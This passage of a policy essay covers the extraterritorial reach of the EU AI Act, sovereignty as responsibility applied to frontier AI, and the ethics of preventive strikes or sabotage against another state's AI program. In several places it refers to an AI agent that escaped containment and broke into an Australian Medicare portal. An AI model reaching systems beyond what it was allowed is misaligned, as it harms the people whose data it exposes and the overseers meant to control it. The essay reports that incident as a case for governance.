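### The Brussels effect

European rules can also change products that Europeans never use. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012 and developed the idea in a 2020 book. In the basic case, a company adopts an EU rule everywhere because that is cheaper than making two versions of its product. Foreign legislatures may then copy the rule, sometimes because companies that already follow it want their competitors to do the same.

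Bradford gives five conditions. The regulator needs a large market, officials able to enforce the rules, and the political will to set strict ones. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than investment funds. And the company must find it impractical to separate its European business from the rest. The iPhone met the last condition. After the EU required USB-C charging ports, Apple put them on new iPhones worldwide in 2023, presumably because making separate phones for Europe would have been inconvenient.

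For frontier AI, the first and fourth conditions clearly hold, since the EU has about 450 million mostly well-off consumers who will not move away. The AI Office is still small. Political will is uncertain too, because in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. However, National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* says the underlying duties have not changed.

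The last condition holds for only some parts of the business. Few companies would train a separate frontier model for Europe, so a rule about security during training, or about testing the underlying model, would tend to apply everywhere. Release is much easier to split by region. A company can delay a model in Europe, switch off a feature there or add a filter for European users. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU an upcoming model that handled images as well as text, while releasing it elsewhere.

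A commentary on Mondaq offers some evidence for the effect in AI. It finds that Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model, to vetted users and without public weights, matched EU guidance on reducing systemic risk. But Anthropic had its own reasons to be careful with a model that was very good at hacking, so the match doesn't show that Brussels caused the decision. The company had also adopted its first policy on testing dangerous models in 2023, before the Act became law.

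Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the Brussels effect was particularly likely for large American companies with high-risk systems. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so nobody can properly test the prediction yet. The evidence for a Brussels effect on frontier models is thin. It would be much stronger if a company changed how it trained or secured a model because of a European demand and kept the change for American users.

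### Two peoples governing themselves

In August 2025 Trump accused countries with digital taxes and technology laws of discriminating against American companies, and threatened them with tariffs and limits on chip exports. A Commission spokesperson answered that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its own territory. The dispute was mainly about other laws, but both sides could make the same arguments about the AI Act.

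The American complaint is partly right if the Brussels effect holds. A user in Ohio might get a model that European officials helped shape, and she can't vote them out. That is the accountability problem Kratsios described at the UN. But the company chooses to apply the EU's rule in Ohio, because it finds one version cheaper than two. Congress could require American companies to offer a different version at home, and they would then have to decide whether the European market was worth the expense of a second version.

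The EU can also say that it is doing what Kratsios told other countries to do. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. If American representatives may decide what American companies build, European representatives may surely decide what those companies sell in Europe. This argument supports the Act's rules for the European market, but it doesn't give the EU general authority over American laboratories.

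### From the *Lotus* to the effects doctrine

On August 2, 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and a court sentenced him to 80 days in prison and a small fine. France protested that Turkey had no right to try a Frenchman for something he did on a French ship in international waters.

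The Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey in 1927, by the president's casting vote after the judges split six to six. It held that a state may not exercise power inside another state's territory without permission, but that it may apply its own laws to events abroad unless a rule forbids it, because "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed." It also mattered that Demons's mistake had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which the judges treated like Turkish territory.

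On this reasoning, the EU may write rules about a training run in Texas but has to enforce them in Europe, for example by fining the company's European business. The *Lotus* decision is weak authority, though. Later treaties reversed its result for collisions at sea, and many lawyers now think that a state needs a real connection to events abroad before it can regulate them.

Effects inside its territory can supply that connection. The United States did more than any other country to establish this effects doctrine. In *United States v. Alcoa* (1945), an American appeals court held that foreign companies could break US competition law by agreeing abroad to limit sales to America, since a state may punish conduct abroad that has "consequences within its borders which the state reprehends." America's allies resented this, and in 1980 Britain passed a law letting its government forbid companies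 to comply with some foreign orders.

The EU has since adopted much the same doctrine. In *Intel v. Commission* (2017), its highest court accepted that EU competition law could apply to an American chipmaker's dealings with a Chinese computer maker if those dealings had foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in Europe. American officials can hardly object to the principle in general, though they may object to its use against American companies.

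It clearly covers an agent that breaks into a French hospital. It is a much worse fit for a laboratory model that has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic, because the effect is far from immediate and will probably never happen. The legal articles on hazardous activities cover such a risk, but they don't give other states the power to regulate it themselves.

### Terms of entry and steering

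In extreme cases, it is easy to distinguish setting terms of entry from steering another people's development. In December the EU began to ban the sale or use within the Union of AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A company can comply by keeping such a system out of Europe. By contrast, a law that closed the EU market to any company that trained a very large model anywhere, for any purpose, would plainly aim to control what Americans build.

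Most of the duties on systemic-risk models fall between these. A developer may secure its model against theft in Texas, but this protects Europeans who would suffer if criminals got a copy. A reasonable test is whether the condition deals with a danger that the sale or the model creates for people in Europe, and whether the company can refuse the condition by leaving the market. The Act mostly passes this test, though a demand that American companies change how they treat users in Ohio, with no benefit to Europeans, would fail it.

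Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, accepts that market rules and development rules are legally different, but thinks the difference matters less in practice because companies can't feasibly build entirely separate products for each market. He has a point about large markets, but the option to leave still matters. An American company could stop selling in Europe and keep training models in Texas. Losing that revenue wouldn't violate American self-determination, which doesn't include a right to European customers.

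Trade law supports this up to a point. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require their fishing boats to protect sea turtles. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled in 1998 that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with others. They did not object to making market access depend on how foreigners fished, and in 2001 they accepted a more flexible version of the ban. An AI rule that accepted equally good safety tests from any country would be more likely to survive a challenge than one that required European tests.

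### American controls on chips

Washington exerts far more influence of this kind through its export controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It also used the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. As a result, a Taiwanese company making a chip for a Chinese customer may need an American license even if no part of the deal takes place in the United States.

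Controls like these are a greater intrusion on self-determination than the AI Act. The EU tells companies what they must do to sell in Europe, and they can keep building if they don't sell there. The chip controls are meant to limit what Chinese companies can build at all, and China can't escape them by giving up American customers. The controls also limit whom a Taiwanese company may sell to. European governments complained about the same kind of limit in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology to supply a Soviet gas pipeline.

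An American official could reply that the United States owns the technology and may set terms for its use. Refusing to supply a country is usually lawful, as the embargo ruling in the Nicaragua case showed. But Europeans also control access to their own market, and both sides use their control to influence what happens elsewhere. If owning the technology justifies the foreign direct product rule, controlling a market seems to justify a safety test.

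The official could also say that export controls are justified because the chips might help China build weapons. That may be correct, but the official would then be giving up the argument that outsiders have no business limiting another people's AI. The only remaining dispute would be about how serious the danger is and who judges it. Washington has already changed its own judgment. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

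America's allies are also exposed to its decisions about who can access AI technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, including EU members such as Poland, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May. Uppsala University (2026) warns that Europe's access to the strongest cyber models depends on a private company and on a license that a foreign government can revoke.

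### Making market access depend on safety tests

LaForge and Orr's proposal on market access would extend the European approach to a group including India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. Those countries have about 2.3 billion people, roughly five times as many as the EU alone. The proposal's requirements would include tests before deployment and independent audits, according to PYMNTS.

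The proposal could work well for demands that cost companies little. A company that earns €5 billion a year in these markets would almost certainly agree to tests that cost it €50 million. If the countries instead demanded a six-month delay that might let a competitor overtake it, the company could decide that it would lose less by leaving. Market access is therefore a promising way to get tests and audits, but it is poorly suited to getting a long pause.

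Tests before deployment would also miss models that companies never deploy. The countries could require any company that sells to them to let auditors examine those models too. This would bring them closer to steering American development, but I think it would still be defensible for models whose escape could endanger people in those countries, provided the auditors looked only for that danger.

Getting the countries to agree is a bigger problem. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* describes middle powers as a disparate group, with Brazil, India and South Africa doubting Canada's standing to lead them. India and Japan were not among the first to sign September's call for controls on frontier AI. Any member that broke with the group could get new models sooner, and Washington could threaten the rest with tariffs or fewer chips. Chinese companies might also fill the gap,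 unless the members held them to the same tests.

Leicht calls the pursuit of leverage unrealistic and would rather these countries work on using AI safely at home. He may be right about India or Brazil for now, but the AI Office is already getting answers from American companies with the leverage of a single market. A few countries could sensibly start by accepting each other's tests and sharing the results. Companies would then have a reason to cooperate, because they could take one test instead of several.

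### A say for those with something to withhold

The EU gains the most from this route, and its citizens gain through the parliament they elect. Britain's influence comes from its skill in testing rather than the size of its market. According to CEPA, its AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of Mythos. That influence depends on Anthropic continuing to invite the institute.

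Kenya has neither advantage. Its economy is less than 1 percent the size of the EU's, so a company could lose the whole Kenyan market with little effect on its revenue. If Kenya demanded its own safety test, Kenyans would most likely get the model late or not at all.

Kenyans may still benefit from European tests. If EU regulation makes a model harder to use for building biological weapons, Kenyans are safer too, because a pandemic would threaten both Europe and Kenya. But the Act requires companies to deal with systemic risks "at Union level", and European officials have no duty to look for dangers that would stay in East Africa. European tests could easily miss a model's unusual ability to stir up ethnic violence in Swahili.

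Market access gives people a say in proportion to what they spend, which has little to do with how much danger they face. Dahl worried that the all-affected principle might give more votes to people who paid more tax, and market access comes fairly close to that. LaForge and Orr's coalition could reduce the unfairness by letting poorer countries join on equal terms and help choose what the tests look for. The larger members would give up very little, and Kenya could add the Swahili test to the list.

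## Sovereignty as responsibility, from mass atrocities to dangerous technology

Kenya's market is too small to give it leverage over AI companies, so it needs another reason for the companies' home governments to listen. It could argue that a state's right to be left alone depends on how well it meets its duties. Diplomats developed this idea to deal with governments that kill their own people or fail to protect them, and two American scholars later tried to extend it to weapons of mass destruction.

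### From Sudan to the World Summit

The idea owes most to Francis Deng, a legal anthropologist and diplomat from Abyei, a region that both Sudan and South Sudan claim. In *Sovereignty as Responsibility*, Deng, Kimaro and colleagues (1996) argued that sovereignty makes a government answerable to its own people and to outsiders, and no longer protects it from interference. They were writing about African civil wars in which governments had neglected the victims.

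Mares (2024), in *Recovering African contestation and innovation in global politics*, traces the argument to Deng's work on people who flee violence without leaving their country. These people don't count as refugees, and their own government can cite sovereignty to keep aid workers out. Deng also described how a newly independent state could exclude part of its people. When Sudanese officials took over some 800 administrative posts from the British, southerners got only four, all junior.

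The debate turned to military intervention after 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Security Council's permission. Five years earlier, the UN had failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda. Canada set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty to find common ground. Its unanimous report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), says that each state must protect its own people, and that other states take over this responsibility when that state can't or won't. The report would allow military force only as a last resort against large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing that is under way or imminent. It says a coup or the jailing of opponents might justify sanctions but not an invasion.

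World leaders accepted a narrower version at the UN's 2005 World Summit, reproduced in the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*. Under paragraph 138, each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. In paragraph 139, the leaders accepted a shared responsibility to help by peaceful means. They also said they were ready to act together "through the Security Council", case by case, if those means were inadequate and a government manifestly failed to protect its people. The declaration is a political commitment, though it draws on binding law such as the Genocide Convention.

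The commissioners had also wanted to include natural disasters that a government could not or would not handle, and had suggested turning to the General Assembly or a regional organization if the Council did nothing. The leaders adopted neither idea. The omission of natural disasters mattered in May 2008, when a cyclone left about 138,000 people dead or missing in Burma and the military government obstructed foreign aid. France's foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, suggested invoking the doctrine, but other governments replied that it did not cover natural disasters. Governments could also argue that it does not cover AI accidents.

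The responsibility to protect can be exercised without soldiers. After Kenya's disputed election of December 2007, violence drove about 700,000 people from their homes. The African Union organized talks under Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, and the rivals agreed to share power. Annan later called this a success for the doctrine. Mares broadly agrees, but notes that no UN resolution formally invoked the doctrine and that other scholars doubt it made much difference to the talks.

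### Libya

On March 17, 2011, with Muammar Gaddafi's forces approaching the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians. It also imposed a no-fly zone and ruled out a foreign occupation force, as Getachew recounts in *The limits of sovereignty as responsibility*. Ten members, including South Africa, voted in favor, while Russia, China, India, Brazil and Germany abstained.

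NATO kept bombing for about seven months, until rebels had overthrown and killed Gaddafi. Russia, China and several other governments accused it of pursuing regime change under a mandate to protect civilians. The 2001 commission had ruled out overthrowing a government as an aim in itself, but accepted that outsiders might have to disable a government's capacity to harm its people. NATO could argue that it had done only this, though its critics could reply that it kept helping the rebels long after the danger to Benghazi had passed.

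That October, Russia and China vetoed a resolution condemning Syria's violence against protesters. Russia's ambassador cited Libya, and South Africa abstained. Moscow also wanted to protect an ally, but Libya had given skeptical governments a good reason to distrust limited mandates. In 2025, twenty years after the summit, the UN secretary-general told member states that responses to atrocities were often late, inconsistent or "undermined by double standards", according to Global Issues' *Responsibility to Protect* (2025).

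### From atrocities to weapons

*A Duty to Prevent* (Feinstein and Slaughter, 2004) applied the same reasoning to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It proposed a collective duty to keep governments that lack internal checks on their power from acquiring or using such weapons. If a government already had them, other states would first have to halt its program and stop it from passing weapons on.

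They wanted states to act early, beginning with measures such as security guarantees, economic aid and inspections. Harsher measures included financial sanctions on rulers and their families, interception of shipments and criminal charges, with force as a last resort. They preferred enforcement by the Security Council. If it was deadlocked, a regional organization could act, then a body such as NATO, and finally a coalition or a single state. The duty would also shift the burden of proof onto the suspected government.

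Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired the 2001 commission, rejected the extension. In *Uneasy Bedfellows*, Evans (2004) argued that law should judge what governments do rather than what kind of governments they are. He also thought the proposal demanded too little evidence, a serious fault a year after the United States had invaded Iraq over weapons that were never found. He held that the less imminent a threat and the weaker the evidence for it, the more multilateral support any coercion needs.

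His first objection is especially convincing for AI. Feinstein and Slaughter worried about closed societies because nobody inside can restrain the ruler and outsiders may discover the danger too late. But internal checks don't help much with an accident that nobody has noticed. The agent that entered the Medicare portal came from a company in a country with elections, courts and a free press, and Australia still heard about it twelve weeks later.

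The UN Security Council's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) took an approach closer to the one Evans wanted, because it applies the same duties to every government. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes it binding. It has three main requirements:

- States must not help private groups that try to acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
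- They must pass and enforce laws that forbid private groups to make, acquire or use these weapons, or to help others do so.
- They must control the weapons and related materials by keeping track of them, guarding them, policing borders and regulating exports.

The Council also created a committee to follow progress, asked states to report within six months, and invited richer ones to help those without the necessary laws or resources. It set no penalty for failure, though it reserved the right to make further decisions.

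The resolution may already affect some AI models. Its definition of related materials includes technology on national control lists that someone could use to design or produce these weapons. If a government listed the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen, it would arguably have to guard them. But it is unclear whether one country's list binds another, and the resolution does not otherwise regulate training.

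### An AI version in four duties

In 2025, Druzin and colleagues proposed a duty to regulate AI, which is part of what applying sovereignty as responsibility to AI would require. That duty alone does not make a state's independence depend on how it handles AI, so the rest of the argument has to come from the older doctrine and Resolution 1540.

| Duty | What a government would have to do | A clear failure |
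|---|---|---|
| Know what companies are training | Make developers register large training runs and hand over safety test results | It does not ask |
| Contain it | Make companies guard model weights and isolate dangerous tests, and be able to stop a run | It has no power to stop a run that it knows is dangerous |
| Warn others | Promptly tell exposed countries about an escape, a theft or a serious flaw | It hides an incident |
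| Accept checks | Let independent inspectors verify the first three | It refuses all inspection |

A government can't contain a model it doesn't know about, or warn anyone that the model has escaped. Outside checks give other countries a reason to believe that government's assurances.

If these duties had applied in June 2026, the United States would probably have failed the first three. Congress had not required OpenAI to register the model, the company did not isolate its agent, and Australia eventually heard from OpenAI rather than from the US government.

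The response to a failure should depend on whether the government was unable or unwilling to act. If Kenya hosted a foreign company's data center but had nobody trained to inspect it, other countries should begin by offering help. This would fit Deng's idea, which he describes in *When Sovereignty Fragments, Who Protects the People?* as mainly an attempt to strengthen states.

If a government can fix the problem but refuses, an inquiry should come first. A small independent team could request records, interview engineers and publish its findings, like the fact-finding missions that the 2001 commission recommended. The government would then get a deadline to fix the problem. If it missed the deadline, other states could stop supplying chips to the company or bar its models from their markets, and the Security Council could make such sanctions binding. These measures should target the company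 and the responsible officials, because the commissioners warned that blanket economic sanctions tend to hurt civilians far more than they influence leaders.

The Medicare intrusion might have justified an inquiry but not sanctions. Even after a serious failure, a government would lose only the right to treat that particular program as a purely domestic matter. After the intervention in Libya, governments would reasonably want any mandate to be narrow and expire on a fixed date. Inspectors sent to check how a company guards its model should not be able to copy its trade secrets or close its laboratory.

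### The original doctrine did not protect foreigners

In the 2005 World Summit Outcome, each state promises to protect "its populations" from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If an American AI model accidentally helped cause an epidemic in Nairobi, the harm there would fall outside the United States' promise, because the people of Nairobi are not its population and the accident would not be one of those four crimes.

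The best reply is that sovereignty also involves duties to outsiders. The commissioners described a "dual responsibility" to respect other states' sovereignty and the rights of people at home. They were probably thinking of invasions rather than escaped software, but the no-harm rule already requires states to exercise due diligence to prevent harm to people abroad.

Outside involvement is also easier to justify when the danger crosses a border. Evans pointed out that the UN Charter gives little basis for intervening in purely internal atrocities but has clear rules for international threats. The Security Council could therefore treat a dangerous AI program as a threat to peace without expanding the 2005 agreement.

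Extending the 2005 agreement to AI would be unwise. In 2009 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon warned that extending it to problems such as climate change would undermine the consensus behind it. Advocates of an AI version can argue that sovereign rights carry duties without claiming that governments accepted this for AI in 2005.

### Nobody agrees on what safe AI is

A government can hardly fail a safety standard that does not exist. Researchers disagree about which tests matter and how much risk is acceptable.

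But most of the four duties concern what a government does, which outsiders can check without settling how dangerous a model is. They can see whether the government has a register, reported an escape and let inspectors in. Resolution 1540 similarly requires "appropriate effective" security measures without setting a technical standard for each laboratory.

That vagueness lets almost any government claim that its measures are appropriate. Containment would be the most difficult case, since competent engineers may disagree about whether a test environment is secure. Penalties should therefore be reserved for plain refusals and concealment, while technical disagreements should lead to further inquiry. Under Evans's rule, a sanction based on disputed evidence would also need much wider support than one based on a hidden theft.

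### The veto

The United States and China host the leading AI developers, and either can veto a binding Security Council resolution against itself. The 2001 commission asked the permanent members not to block action against atrocities when their vital interests were not at stake. That request would not help here, because both governments consider AI a vital interest.

Much of the AI version can work without the Council. The EU can already demand answers from companies that sell there, the Dutch government can restrict exports of chipmaking machines, and the General Assembly can recommend measures. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully, which could help an inquiry pass, but permanent members have rarely followed this rule.

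The history of Resolution 1540 is somewhat encouraging. The five permanent members debated an American draft for months before opening it to the elected members, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, describes the result as a code of conduct that all five could accept. It restrained private groups but not the five members' own arsenals.

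A similar resolution on AI would reach further, because private companies build the most advanced American and Chinese models. That wider reach would make it more useful to Kenya but also harder to pass. The permanent members might accept a duty to keep dangerous models away from criminals, since it would also protect their companies from theft. They would probably resist a duty to let foreigners inspect training runs.

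### Strong states would judge weak ones

Powerful countries have already misused the doctrine. Mares notes that Russia invoked the responsibility to protect when it invaded Georgia in 2008, although no single state can declare that its own action qualifies. An AI version would need the same restriction, or the United States could declare a rival's program irresponsible whenever that suited American companies.

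Critics also think the doctrine weakens self-determination. The political theorist Philip Cunliffe, whom Mares discusses, argues that a government responsible to outsiders becomes less accountable to its own people. Getachew objects that the doctrine treats people as passive and in need of protection rather than as citizens. Mares replies that appeals to "the people" can leave out those whom a government refuses to recognize, such as the Rohingya in Myanmar.

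Cunliffe's objection would be strong if inspectors told Kenya how to use AI in its hospitals. It is much weaker if they ask whether an American company has secured a model that could endanger Kenyans, because the American government was never accountable to Kenyans.

The best protection against unequal treatment is to give every state the same duties and start inspections with the most capable developers. Feinstein and Slaughter did the opposite when they exempted China for practical reasons. Under equal duties, Kenya would have very little to report because it has no frontier training runs, and it could help choose the inspectors.

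Even if all states had the same duties, they would not face the same penalties, because few countries could sanction the United States without serious harm to themselves. States could partly correct for this by agreeing not to punish anyone for conduct that goes unpunished in the leading developer states. This would let a few careless governments escape punishment, but it would probably add little danger because the most capable models are in the United States and China.

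## Osirak, Iran and the ethics of force against another state's AI program

If a government hid its AI incidents, turned away inspectors and ignored sanctions, a frightened rival might consider bombing its data centers. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programs.

### Israel's strike on Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor that became known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon", according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. On June 7, 1981, before the reactor started up, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in less than two minutes. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021).

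Twelve days later, in *Resolution 487* (1981), the UN Security Council strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation of the Charter". All 15 members voted in favor, including the United States. The Council noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, while Israel had not joined. It held that Iraq was entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions on Israel.

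The Council also recognized the "inalienable sovereign right" of Iraq and all other states to technological and nuclear development for peaceful purposes, consistent with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. A government whose AI data center had been bombed would quote that passage, but its case would be weaker than Iraq's if it had never let anyone inspect the data center.

### Did the strike delay an Iraqi bomb?

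Supporters of the raid point out that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the American-led coalition in 1991. Reiter gives the raid little credit for this, because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Estimates of its potential annual output ranged from about 1 kilogram (the CIA) to 8 (the Israelis), and even the most compact bomb needs about 5. Diverting enough for one weapon would have taken some 1,200 movements of radioactive rods. French technicians were always on site, and France could have stopped supplying fuel.

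After the raid, Iraq hid its program from inspectors. The program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. In 1990 its head expected to have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's argument the best one on the other side. Tamsett argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, which proved too difficult to finish by 1991. Reiter replies that inspections would have blocked the plutonium route anyway, and that Iraq had not solved several bomb design problems common to both routes.

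Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used newer Iraqi sources and found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also triggered a covert weapons program "that did not previously exist", the kind of program Israel was trying to prevent. Reiter dates Saddam's order to build a bomb to 1979, before the raid, but his source is the memoir of an Iraqi physicist, Khidhir Hamza, whose coauthor on an earlier article came to think he exaggerated.

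In August 1981 the US State Department's intelligence branch judged that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have "heightened Iraq's interest" in nuclear weapons, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). Only the 1991 war and the inspections that followed stopped the program. That war began because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which Israel could not have counted on in 1981.

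### Iran since June 2025

Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, suggested that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the program is. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while one that can already produce bomb material, such as Iran, may speed up its program.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign. They destroyed or badly damaged all of its enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which IAEA inspectors have never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared that plant only on June 12, and the bombing began on the day the inspectors were due to visit, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares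 do Irã* (2026). The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

The IAEA can no longer verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, though Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the program. Before the strikes, IAEA inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the uranium was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

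In October 2025 Iran declared its 2015 nuclear agreement over. The United States and Israel went to war with it again on February 28, 2026, and the heaviest fighting wound down in April. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By mid-November, inspectors had entered only the Bushehr power plant. Iran argued that it did not have to accept full monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack it.

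The strikes almost certainly reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium, at least at its known plants. Nobody has shown publicly that Iran is now building a bomb, and it has long denied wanting one. But outsiders know much less about its uranium than they did before the first strikes, and the attackers were at war with Iran again within nine months.

### Preemptive and preventive force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state has to wait until it is attacked before using force to defend itself.

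Those who think it need not wait usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned it. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

Force that meets this test is preemptive because it responds to an imminent attack, whereas preventive force responds to a threat that is not yet imminent. McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, notes that lawyers still argue about preemption but agree that preventive war is illegal. The Bush administration blurred the distinction in 2002, when it claimed a right to "act preemptively" against attacks whose time and place were uncertain.

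The Osirak raid was preventive, since the reactor was not running and Iraq had no bomb. The June 2025 strikes on Iran are somewhat harder to classify, because Israel and Iran had already fired missiles at each other in 2024. Even so, neither a uranium stockpile nor an AI training run is an imminent attack.

### Three views on acting early

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer argues that Webster's test makes states wait too long. He would let a state strike first against a "sufficient threat", which requires a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a great increase in risk if the state waits. His example is Israel's first strike in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser had announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be Israel's destruction. Walzer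 thinks that Egypt probably did not plan to attack first and that Israel was justified anyway.

Walzer rejects war against a rival merely because its power is growing. An ordinary arms race doesn't count as a threat either, unless one side breaks "some formally or tacitly agreed-upon limit". On this view, the AI race gives neither the United States nor China grounds for an attack. A secret training run that broke a treaty would be more serious, but his three conditions would still have to be met.

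The American legal philosopher David Luban (2016), in an article first published in English in 2004 as *Preventive War*, argues from consequences instead. He argues that a general license for preventive war would make wars too frequent and too routine, because nearly every government can find a future threat in a rival's growing strength. He allows a narrow exception for serious threats from rogue states, meaning roughly states with a militaristic ideology, a record of violence and a growing capacity for more. But he excludes threats whose gravity doesn't come from the target's deliberate actions, so an accidental loss of control over an AI system would fall outside his exception, however many people it might kill.

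*The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) would permit some preventive attacks but take the decision away from the attacker. A government would first present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body judge the attack afterward. If that body found that the government had been wrong about the threat or had used too much force, the government would face penalties. States that had opposed a justified attack could also face penalties. To stop a powerful country from refusing to pay, the scheme could require it to put assets in escrow beforehand. If the Council blocked action, the government could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

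The proposal's strength is that it penalizes overconfidence. The coalition is harder to defend, because China would probably not accept a judgment on its AI program from a group that excluded China. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), a reply to the proposal, disputes the moral case for preventive force itself.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies ideas from nuclear deterrence to AI. It predicts that major powers may soon be in a standoff it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly, then openly, and as a last resort with physical attacks. The threat of sabotage would deter every country from trying.

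The authors deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities and compare themselves to Cold War analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. But they also recommend ways to keep the standoff stable, including clear understandings about which projects would provoke a response, data centers far from cities, and inspections. These measures would make a standoff safer if there had to be one. Still, recommending that governments maintain deterrence means recommending that they keep making threats, and Article 2(4) forbids threats of force as well as force.

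*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) presents a standoff of this kind as a possible default, but one that would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and could sabotage it. The paper's precedents include Allied sabotage of the Nazi nuclear program and cyberattacks on Iran's. These show that sabotage happens, but in each case only one side was attacking the other's program, so they are weak evidence that two rivals can restrain each other for years.

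*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but warns that it risks military escalation. If developers protected their projects well enough to stop covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left. This is awkward because good security also keeps a dangerous model away from criminals.

Countries with little capacity for sabotage would have no part in this standoff. Kenyans might be safer if fear of each other made the United States and China more cautious, but nobody would have to consult them on which projects were too dangerous, and they would suffer with everyone else if deterrence failed.

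### Testing an AI strike

Suppose Chinese officials believe that a training run in Texas will soon produce an AI system that nobody can control, and they consider destroying the data center. Any rule that lets the United States bomb a Chinese data center would also let China bomb one in Texas. McMahan raises the same problem with the Bush administration's reasons for attacking Iraq in 2003, which could also have justified an attack on the United States.

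The first condition for a just war is a just cause. Nobody in Texas intends to harm China, so Walzer's test isn't met, and Luban's exception doesn't apply to an accident. McMahan is more open to acting early. He imagines a man who will soon be temporarily paralyzed. An enemy tells the man that he intends to kill him during the paralysis, and the man finds detailed plans for the murder in the enemy's diary. The police don't believe him, and he has nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks the man is permitted to kill the enemy first. A country that expected a rival to gain overwhelming power through AI might see itself in the same position, since it could not defend itself later. But a rival's growing capability is much weaker evidence of hostile intent than the written plans the man found.

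McMahan also asks whether the people who would be bombed have done anything to deserve attack. A technician who maintains the cooling system in Texas has threatened nobody. Killing her might be justified as a lesser evil if it prevented a catastrophe, but it would still wrong her, so it would require a stronger reason than killing an attacker in self-defense.

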